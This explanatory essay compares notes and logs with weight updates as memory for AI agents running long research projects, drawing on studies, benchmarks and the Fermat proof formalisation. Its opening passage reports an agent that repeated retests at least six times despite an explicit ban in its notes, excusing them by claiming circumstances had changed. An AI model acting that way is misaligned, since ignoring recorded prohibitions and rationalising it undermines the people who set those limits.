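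On the faster one, the notes warned that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting, and they forbade any retest. The agent tried it at least six times anyway. According to Chandran and colleagues, agents excused such retests by claiming that the circumstances were different this time. They also blame limited context and missing records, but in this case the ban was in the notes. The agent's willingness to retest was a fault at Amazon, but more of it would have helped the Dublin agent when it moved to CIFAR-100. Both agents needed a way to tell whether the circumstances had changed.

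The Amazon agents also got stuck until something outside the main loop redirected them. People did this on the faster system, while on the slower one a second model reviewed the history whenever five experiments had passed without a sizeable gain. The slower system was scored on how often a list of six similar books included the customer's next purchase. After the reviewing model suggested that the problem lay in the input data, the score rose from 5.48 to 5.98 per cent in three experiments. It eventually peaked at 6.90 per cent, against 3.79 per cent for a design that had taken engineers four weeks. The team added its agents one after another, so extra time may explain some of the gain, and it never erased the notes to test how much they helped.

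*Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with and without memory, but only on single tasks. The agent assisted a six-week chemistry project on docking (predicting how a small molecule fits onto a protein). The project produced 195 runs and 109 memory entries, and a human researcher made each design decision. The team then replayed four tasks from their projects. When setting up a docking run, the agent passed all ten checks with its memory and between one and four without it.

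Those checks favour memory, because earlier mistakes had taught the agent what to look for. In one case, a batch had run with settings meant for a shorter molecule, finished without an error message and produced misleading scores. Notes are clearly good at preventing known mistakes like this, but they did not prevent the project's most serious error, docking against the wrong part of the protein. The scores there looked better, so the agent's record seemed to confirm the choice. The researchers found the error only after their collaborators pointed to a revised paper and a search turned up an experimentally measured structure.

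No study published in 2026 seems to have run the same research project, lasting several weeks, with and without wiping the model's memory. Qin and colleagues made that comparison, but only on short tasks. On one group of problems, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol time limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Memory improved the final result less as the limit grew, because an agent that started without memory had time to catch up.

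Extrapolating that trend to ten weeks would be a mistake, because the Dublin project had room for only about a hundred experiments, and an agent without a log would have had little chance to rediscover what it had lost. An experiment with three runs using the log and three without it would take 14,400 GPU-hours and cost about $43,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

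## What learning in the weights adds

After ten weeks, the Dublin agent had a log of about a hundred experiments and the same weights as on its first day. Some of its failures came from poor judgement, which a better log would have done little to fix. A model gets its judgement from training, so developers could try to improve that judgement by continuing to train the model during the project.

Training a finished model further on new material is called fine-tuning. The network predicts each token of the new text, a program measures the error ℓ (the loss), and every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

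W ← W − η ∇ℓ(W)

W stands for the weights, η for the step size, and ∇ℓ for how the error changes with each weight. To save computation, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. The adapter replaces each large matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter 128 numbers wide, developers train about one million weights instead of nearly 17 million.

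### Text and weights as places to store knowledge

Keeping knowledge as text has different strengths from keeping it in the weights. For capacity, correction and sharing, the table follows the comparison in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Text that the model reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Files can grow without limit, but the window can't | Fixed by the size of the network |
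| Cost per use | Grows with the amount of text | Nothing beyond running the model |
| Precision of recall | Exact wording, if the text is in the window | Approximate |
| Generalisation | Better at drawing conclusions from new facts | Better at new problems, after enough practice |
| Skill | Whatever instructions can convey | Can improve with practice |
| Correction | Edit or delete a line | Hard to remove one item without disturbing others |
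| Sharing | Any model can read it | Works only in copies of the same network |

Being able to correct stored conclusions matters in research because many early ones turn out to be wrong. In the invented cropping example, the agent could fix its log by rewriting one entry. If developers had already trained the model on the wrong conclusion, it would be spread over millions of weights that are also used for other things, and nobody could identify which part to delete.

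Sharing is less one-sided than the table suggests. A laboratory can load an adapter into a thousand agents without any of them using tokens to read its contents. But the adapter is useless once the laboratory switches to a different model, while the new model can read the old log on its first day. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a ten-week project can easily switch models partway through.

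### New facts are more useful in context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalize better from facts in their context window than from facts they were fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or placed the facts in its context window, then asked it questions that required a small step beyond those facts.

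One set of facts described fictional celebrities, for example by naming a woman and then the film she had directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. With the facts in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, scoring well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

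Context also did better on comparisons between nonsense creatures and on simple syllogisms, but by a smaller margin. The most realistic test used 2,200 short documents describing 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with made-up words. Context had a moderate advantage on this test. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the training documents gave only a category's parent category, both methods did poorly at inferring the rest.

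This study also ran into the limits of context. For the largest document sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the window, partly because the model got confused as the text grew longer.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with in-context learning. They had a model rephrase and reverse each fact, and draw conclusions by reading each document alongside all the others, then added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as putting the documents in context, and in many cases better.

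For a research project, this result is a reason not to simply train a model on its own log. An entry might record that experiment 3 added multi-head attention and lost 1.13 points. A model trained on this sentence could probably complete it, but might not recall experiment 3 when asked which kinds of change have hurt accuracy. The study used a 2024 model and artificial facts, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

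### Catastrophic forgetting

The other problem with training on new material is catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores everything in the same weights, and a step that reduces the error on new text takes no account of anything else. A network with two weights is enough to show it. Its prediction is

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at zero. Suppose that the first fact is that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The second fact is that the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training pushes w₁ down to 0. The network now has the second fact right, but for the first it gives 0.5 instead of 1.

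The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would satisfy both facts. Training on the second fact alone cannot find this solution because its error does not depend on w₂, but training on both facts together finds it. This is why the most successful remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Other remedies penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier material, or use an older copy of the network to generate imitations of the old data.

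None of these methods has eliminated forgetting. Adapters are of limited help because, according to Dorovatas and colleagues, merging adapter updates remains difficult and small adapters can make forgetting worse. Repeated training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, a separate problem called loss of plasticity.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that they can learn again. Its published tests used networks far smaller than today's language models. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a stake in the claim and a good opportunity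 to prove it.

### Why a few days of experience are hard to learn from

The Dublin agent's project ran 150 training jobs in ten weeks. If developers updated the agent's weights every three days, each update would have about six new results to train on. Fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well.

The results also don't identify what the model should learn. A drop of 0.5 points shows that a change failed, but not which step in the agent's reasoning was wrong. Developers would need either someone to supply a correct version of that step or enough attempts for reinforcement learning to find which habits lead to good results.

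Every update also produces a slightly different model. Before using each new version, developers would have to check that it still writes correct code, follows instructions and behaves safely. Choosing good training settings for each update takes further work. If a company updated a single model for all its users, one project's mistaken conclusions would affect everyone else's work. A separate adapter for each project avoids this, but each adapter then learns from only one project's experience.

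### Compressing what the model reads

Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by updating the weights only for the text at hand. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer that attends only to the last 8,000 tokens and stores what came earlier by training on it while reading:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one before seeing it.
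2. A program averages the prediction errors and takes one gradient step, which changes only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

For b tokens in each batch, the i-th update is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens in that batch. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore changes the weights 128 times. In a small trial, doing this to an ordinarily trained network helped only slightly, because ordinary training makes weights that work well as they are, not weights that improve quickly. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the same steps on every training text and adjusted the starting weights to reduce the total error along the way. The method is "end-to-end" because training and use minimise the same error.

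On books of up to 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next word slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. But when asked to find a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, it succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. Six per cent is about the chance that a randomly placed passkey falls within the last 8,000 tokens, which the model can still see, so the changing weights seem to have kept the gist of the text but none of the passkeys.

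A research agent with this kind of memory might have a good sense of how a project was going but be unable to say which learning rate it used last week. Training the model also took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training at short lengths.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) left the weights frozen and trained a key-value cache instead. Epoch AI's essay suggested this kind of learned cache as a way to store experience. The trained cache, called a cartridge, is much smaller than the cache for the full text, and the server loads it in place of that cache.

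Their first attempt trained the cartridge to predict the text itself. It memorised the text perfectly in 107 times less memory, but it made the model worse at answering questions. They got good results with a method they call self-study:

1. The model reads part of the text and holds a conversation with itself about it, asking and answering questions.
2. A program compares the model's next-token probabilities in two cases, one with the text in the window and one with only the cartridge.
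3. Training changes the cartridge to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first.

On texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context, used 38.6 times less memory and let a server produce 26.4 times as much output. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model translated from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, using a 484,000-token textbook. It did clearly better with a cartridge of the whole book than with the first 130,000 tokens in its window. Users can also load several cartridges together without retraining them.

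At the same rate of compression, the estimated 67,000-token log of a hundred experiments would take up as much memory as about 1,700 tokens. But a log changes after every experiment, and retraining the cartridge each time would probably offset much of the saving. Cartridges are better suited to the stable parts of a project, such as the background papers.

### Letting the model write its own lessons

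In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model turn new text into training material. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, a copy trains on that list, and the copy then answers questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for lists that lead to better answers. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training on the passage, 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself, and 47.0 per cent after training on its own lists. As in the work of Lampinen and colleagues, the model learned more from worked-out consequences than from the original sentences. Forgetting remained a problem as the updates accumulated.

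In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce forgetting. Their network contains a very large table of memory entries, and each token uses only a few of them. Training on new facts changes only the entries that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. After the network learned new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 71 per cent with a LoRA adapter.

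In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has an example of the right behaviour in its context. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that models trained this way learned new tasks better and forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning. One reason may be that the student trains on text in its own style, so less about it has to change.

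| Method | Parameters | Test |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | Predicting text in books of up to 128,000 tokens |
| Cartridges | 8 billion | Questions about documents of up to 484,000 tokens |
| Self-adapting models | 7 billion | Questions about short passages |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | Learning new facts without losing old ones |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion | Learning new skills and facts |

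Nobody tested any of these methods on a long project. The models are far smaller than those laboratories would use for research, and most of the tests measure how well a model remembers a text, not whether an agent gets better at its job.

### Memory and practice on the same puzzles

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared using notes with training the weights on the same tasks, which researchers had seldom done. They work at Unify, which builds agent systems, but they did not test Unify's harness.

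The experiment uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the ARC tests. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, such as drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, with a new grid each time, sometimes after a gap of more than a hundred puzzles. The agent can ask for up to eight examples and give up to eight wrong answers, and it loses one point for each. It loses 16 points for an unsolved puzzle.

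After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze everything the agent had learned and gave it two tests of 100 puzzles, one with new grids for the 25 known rules and one with rules it had never met. They compared the cost with that of the same agent after a complete wipe:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Here U is the average cost of the agent that kept its experience, and U₀ is that of the wiped agent.

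An agent can write good notes and still not benefit from them. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash, working in a harness called prime-agent, wrote a rule in words for each of the 25 kinds of puzzle. At the start of each puzzle, the harness showed the agent at most six of its notes, chosen before the agent knew which puzzle was coming. Puzzles for which the agent already had a note came back 154 times, but the harness showed the right note only 40 times. On those 40, the agent solved every puzzle and used 10.6 per cent of its budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7 per cent, about the same as an agent with no memory.

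This was mostly a fault in the harness, and better instructions largely fixed it. When the researchers told GLM to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples and store it under the puzzle's name, its saving on known rules rose to 74 per cent, but it still saved almost nothing on new rules.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, using a method called DAgger:

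1. The small model plays a puzzle in the harness.
2. For each position it reached, GLM writes the reply that it would have given there.
3. A LoRA adapter for the small model trains on these replies, together with those from all earlier puzzles.
4. The small model plays on with the new adapter.

Imitating GLM in positions the small model itself reached matters because a beginner makes mistakes that an expert's games would not contain. The table shows the share the small model saved with each kind of help.

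| What the small model kept | Known rules (%) | New rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| GLM's notes and programs, with instructions for using them | 34 | −5 |
| All 71 of GLM's saved files, in every prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | 57 | 29 |
| Its own tested programs, which software ran automatically | 65 | 3 |

For known rules, text did as well as training once it reliably reached the model, but only training helped with new rules. After training, the small model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, up from between 13 and 26.

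Part of this gain came from learning to use the agent framework. The untrained model solved about 31 of the new puzzles in a plain question-and-answer loop but about 12 fewer in the framework, often because the software could not read its replies. An untrained model given a page of advice on how to play solved between 22 and 33. The trained model did better than all of these, so it had also improved at the puzzles themselves, by perhaps 18 in a hundred.

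Two results make it less likely that the notes fell short of learning in the weights just because they were badly written. GLM wrote the small model a letter containing whatever it thought would help on future puzzles, but the letter saved nothing on new rules. The researchers also gave GLM itself the 131 small functions from which the puzzle rules were built. GLM used them in less than a tenth of the test puzzles and saved nothing. A stronger model might have made better use of the letter or the functions.

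The small model learned by copying GLM, which solves well over 90 per cent of these puzzles. A research project may not have such help, because a laboratory already using its best model has no better one to copy. When the small model was trained by reinforcement learning on wins and losses alone, its progress stalled because it won too rarely to learn from the results. Self-distillation made the small model worse, because it often mistook the teacher's move for one it had already made.

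Training also used much more material than you might expect from 200 puzzles. GLM supplied 21,047 replies, or 21.3 million tokens, about 162 times what the small model's window could hold. Training took 263 GPU-hours. Including GLM's replies, it cost about $1,250, which is cheap for a laboratory.

The model did about as well on rules it had last practised long before as on recent ones, probably because each round of training replayed all the earlier puzzles. But the researchers did not test whether training had made the model worse at anything other than puzzles.

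In another experiment, one model learned from several users at once, each with 25 rules of their own. The share saved on new rules rose from 29 per cent with one user to 40 per cent with two. With four users it was 39 per cent, but longer training on the same records raised it to 46 per cent. The model seems to have learned something more general from the more varied experience.

### Training a model to use its notes

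Practice can also improve the way a model uses its memory. Engram, a company that sells memory systems for agents and is unrelated to MIT's Engram, describes an experiment in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). It gave models a fixed set of notes and trained them with reinforcement learning on questions about three collections of documents: about 100 million tokens of files from an invented law firm, the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own workspace.

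A separate agent running Claude models had written the notes, and the model in training could only read them. For each question, it could open notes, search the original files, or do both. The reward was higher for accurate answers and lower for answers that used more resources. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, on Qwen 3.8 27B for two of the collections and on GLM-5.3 Flash for the third. The test questions differed from the training questions.

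Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the collection, over the same model using the same notes and a carefully tuned prompt. The trained models also beat leading models that had the notes but not the training. Training cost 5 to 30 per cent as much as writing the notes.

After training ended, agents kept editing the notes, changing 23 million tokens of text in all, and the trained model still did better than the untrained one. It seems to have learned habits, such as which notes to open first and when to check the original file, since the edits should have hurt it badly if it had memorised the notes.

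A company ran these tests on the kind of product it sells, and one of the three collections was its own. The tasks were questions with gradable answers, so the company had plenty of practice material. A research project has few such questions. Still, this kind of training might help with the failures Trehan and Chopra saw, where the agent did not follow its own correct notes.

### Combining notes and training

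Dorovatas and colleagues argue that agents need both kinds of learning, and they propose a design with three parts: a core model that holds general abilities, a working memory that consists of the model's current context, and a long-term memory that stores past experience outside the model. While working, the agent learns only by writing to this store and reading from it. Between periods of work, and only after enough experience has built up, developers train the core model on selected material from the store.

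The argument for combining a text store with occasional training is that each method has a weakness when used alone. A frozen model has to read more text as its store grows, and its accuracy falls. A model that trains on every new experience forgets old ones. Training less often gives the model fewer chances to forget, and the store keeps old records available for replay during training. The training is meant to build skills rather than memorise records, so exact facts can stay in the text, where the agent can look them up and correct them.

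This is a position paper from 24 researchers and reports no experiments. It leaves open how to decide which experiences to train on and how to tell whether an update has done harm. Other work supports parts of it. The most successful methods for training on new text all use in-context learning to produce the training material. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its context window, self-study had the model quiz itself on the text, and self-distillation trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that could see an example. Models seem to understand a new fact better by reading it in context, and then to keep that understanding through training.

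For the Dublin project, such a design would leave most things in the log, including the ban on training on the login node and the results of a hundred experiments. The skill of reading training curves is a better candidate for the weights. The project produced about 150 curves with known outcomes, which is probably too few to train on, but a laboratory running a hundred such projects would have about 15,000. Lenton and colleagues saw gains from adding users, which suggests that pooling experience across projects could work.

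Pooling would also spread mistakes. If the wrong conclusion from the cropping run went into the training data, every agent in the laboratory would start with a slight bias against cropping, and nobody could find the reason in any log. Checking the notes against the transcripts before training would be safer, because afterwards nobody could fix a mistake by editing a single line.

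## Whether outside memory is enough for automated AI research

Training on pooled experience, as Dorovatas and colleagues propose, is worth its risks only if models can't sustain a research project with notes alone. People who follow AI disagree about whether notes are enough, and much of the disagreement is about what research skill consists of and where a model can get it.

### Three positions

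The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a widely read case that notes are not enough. In June 2025 he called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, according to Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Applied to research, the argument goes roughly like this:

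1. Researchers get good by making many attempts and seeing how each one turns out.
2. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully put it into words.
3. A frozen model carries nothing from one session to the next except text.
4. A frozen model therefore can't build up this skill during a project, however long it works.
5. Running a research project for weeks takes this skill.
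6. Frozen agents will therefore remain assistants, and people will go on deciding what to try next.

The assumption that the skill has to come from the project itself is doubtful. People have few other ways to get it, but a model may have practised on an enormous number of problems before its release.

The opposing argument is that text can replace most weight updates:

1. What a project has to remember is mostly facts, results and reasons, and text stores these exactly.
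2. A model reads fast enough to take in a whole project's log at the start of every session.
3. Models are getting better at writing and using notes, and developers can train them to do both.
4. General skill improves with each new model, which can read the notes its predecessor left.
5. Updating the weights during a project therefore adds little.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, takes roughly this position. He expects that scaling up current systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still transform the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". It is unclear from that remark whether he expected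 the solution to come from notes or from changes to the weights.

Developers could train note-taking directly. After a model finishes a task and writes its notes, a fresh copy gets the notes and a new task. The reward is based on how well the model and the copy did, minus a penalty for long notes. Some of the new tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

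Project logs are unlikely to run out of space in the context window. At the rate estimated for the Dublin project, 67,000 tokens in ten weeks, a log would take about 75 weeks to fill half of a million-token window, and newer models would almost certainly arrive long before then. It is less certain that models can draw conclusions from that much text, as the tests of counting and comparing showed.

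A third group expects weight-based learning to arrive soon and to matter a great deal when it does. In their view, today's models are an overhang, a stock of ability that one missing part holds back:

1. Models already hold more knowledge in their weights than any person, and they learn quickly from text in the window.
2. Nothing moves what they learn in the window into the weights.
3. Researchers have methods that do this in small networks.
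4. If one of these methods works at full size, models will start to accumulate experience quite suddenly, because everything else is already in place.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Two designs from Google had raised hopes of this. Titans adds a small module that updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that resist forgetting. The model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest models in the other weight-update experiments. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", and that people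 still have to prepare neat packages of data for such systems.

The small scale is a good reason to doubt that weight-based learning is close, but not a decisive one, because a lab with a working method would have little reason to publish it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest project that agents with frozen weights have completed with a detailed public record is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Mathematicians have since wanted to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant for this work.

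Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion tokens. The proof has 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People supplied the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities, but no mathematics.

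The agents' first attempts failed because of poor memory. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members built the remedy.

The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the state of the project in a shared graph of theorems. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe how it works:

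1. An agent that can't prove a theorem outright writes a proof that takes several smaller statements for granted. Lean checks that the theorem really would follow from them.
2. Each smaller statement becomes a separate task, called a card, with a description in ordinary language so that others can find it by searching.
3. Any agent can pick an open card and either prove the statement, disprove it or split it again.
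4. When every statement beneath a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved. This continues up the graph to the final goal.

Nobody can edit a statement or a proof after submitting it, so later work can't break it.

The record helped agents reuse old work. On the tenth day of the project, according to Anthropic's day-by-day timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. The agent explained in its update that a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part in a different form.

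The record also helped agents catch errors that ordinary notes would have passed on. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch above it before 1 p.m. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewing agent, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. In the invented cropping example, a wrong note survived five sessions because nobody had to test it. On Prove2Me, a false statement can stay open for a while, but no agent can prove it.

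An agent team later repeated the proof without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, using a third as many output tokens as the first team. One agent led and the others helped. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database, and kept their code in Git. The repeat was easier because the agents started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Still, it suggests that better models need less specialised software to stay organised, though these agents did need a shared record.

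The Fermat project is strong evidence that agents with frozen weights can carry out work far larger than any context window. At ten tokens per line, the finished proof would fill about 130 windows of a million tokens each. The project is weaker evidence about memory over weeks, since the longer of its two runs took 11 days.

### How splitting reduces the need for memory

No agent had to read those 130 windows. Dividing six billion output tokens by the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved gives about 200,000 tokens per theorem, a fifth of a million-token window. More generally, if a project produces T tokens of text and splits into n equal pieces, an agent working on one piece needs about

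T / n + k × s

tokens, where k is the number of other pieces it depends on and s is the length of the statement that sums up each of them. If a typical theorem relied on 20 others with statements of 500 tokens each (both guesses), the second term would add only 10,000 tokens.

The same formula gives a similar answer for the Dublin project. Its estimated ten million tokens of transcript, split into a hundred experiments, come to 100,000 each, and the whole log adds 67,000. So size was not the Dublin agent's main problem. In Lean, a theorem's statement contains everything needed to use the theorem, so an agent can safely ignore the proof. A log entry is never complete in this way, as the Dublin agent's mixup result showed.

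The table compares the two projects on four conditions that make splitting work.

| Condition | Fermat proof | Dublin network |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can state the pieces in advance | Largely, because Wiles's argument supplies the outline | Only partly, because each result affects the next choice |
| Each piece has its own check | Lean accepts or rejects every proof | Accuracy, with some noise, after hours of training |
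| Good pieces add up to a good whole | Logic guarantees it | Two changes that help separately may clash |
| Finished pieces stay finished | Always | Not always, as with mixup |

Some AI research meets most of these conditions. Agents can speed up a piece of code while tests confirm that its output hasn't changed, write a set of independent evaluation tasks, or repeat published experiments. Building Anthropic's C compiler was a similar job. Designing a network and finding out why a model behaves oddly meet few of the conditions. The cosmology solver was in between because it had an excellent test oracle but the work was hard to divide among agents.

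Splitting also suits the way agents cooperate. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A Prove2Me card lets them treat each other as tools.

Wiles's outline made a big difference. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do. Claude also uses Lean on new mathematics, formalising parts of a proof as it goes to check its hypotheses. Lean can confirm that each step is true, but not that the steps will lead to a useful result.

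An attempt on P versus NP shows the difference. The open question is whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) describes a public project in which every result has to pass Lean. After about 20 hours, its agents had proved 457 lemmas, and Maier saw nothing in them to suggest that an answer was closer. Twenty hours is far too short to call the attempt a failure. But the Fermat team could count the open statements left under its final theorem, while the P versus NP team can learn much less from its count of proved lemmas.

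### Choosing experiments

If frozen models lack the skill researchers get from experience, they should be poor at choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt at each as the baseline. The models designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and interpreted the results.

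The score measures how much computing the experiments needed, so a researcher who matches the best expert with half the GPU time has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, which means experiments that took the expert 40 GPU-hours would take the model about 17. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. The baseline is also weaker than "the best of 24 experts" suggests, because if each expert took one problem, it is the best of about three people for each problem.

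Even so, TasteVal is a serious problem for the view that research skill has to come from experience on the job. Opus 5.5 had no such experience in its weights and still chose experiments at least as well as good human researchers. The results also support the idea that new models can replace learning during a project. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would grow by about 70 per cent over ten weeks, and a lab would get the improvement just by switching to newer models as they came out. That much improvement would be a good result for a person after ten weeks of practice.

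TasteVal provides much less evidence about memory. An attempt could use at most 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of clock time, so no project lasted longer than five days. The models also received a fixed problem and a way to score their progress, so TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick interesting problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

### Faster progress with people still involved

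METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's contribution to the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

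The estimate weakens a conclusion people often draw from Patel's argument, that AI progress will be slow because models can't learn on the job. Even if frozen agents remain assistants, they can apparently still speed up AI development a great deal, as long as they do enough of the work. Anyone who still expects slow progress needs a further reason why fast assistants wouldn't be enough.

The estimate can't show whether the agents could manage without people. Anthropic employs many researchers who remember what happened last month, know which results to distrust and decide what to do next, and they may be supplying the memory that the agents lack. This is hard to judge from outside because the redactions hide how much of the speed-up came from long independent projects and how much from thousands of short tasks. The qualifier "well-specified" also matters, because it excludes most of the work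 for which nobody has written down what success would look like.

Long projects are also difficult for outside evaluators to test. Before the release of Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR had access to the model for ten business days, a fifth of the length of the Dublin project, and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has a clear score.

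### Vague goals and slow feedback

Some of the most important AI research has no test oracle. Much safety research, for example, concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet, so no program can check whether a proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident, and a model has to pick the better one in each pair.

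Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance. Anthropic has released two newer versions since then. The test measures agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

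Nobody has tested a model's choice of experiments and its judgement of proposals on the same scale, but the contrast between TasteVal and TASTE fits the way developers train models. They can give a model plenty of practice at problems with a score, but Epoch AI points out that it can take months to form hypotheses and run experiments before there is any sign of whether a research strategy was good. A goal such as "make the model more honest" adds another difficulty, because turning it into something measurable is much of the research. Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements matched their intended meaning, and Prove2Me relies on people to check the main goal, definitions and milestones.

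People get much of their judgement from watching projects succeed and fail, but this feedback is slow, which limits learning from notes as well as learning in the weights. The Dublin project produced about a hundred results, but only one outcome that bears on whether its direction was worth ten weeks of work. An agent could put that outcome in a note or train on it, but either way it would learn little from a single case. A laboratory running a hundred such projects at a time would collect about 500 outcomes a year. That might be enough to start training on, although by the end of the year some would probably concern questions that no longer mattered.
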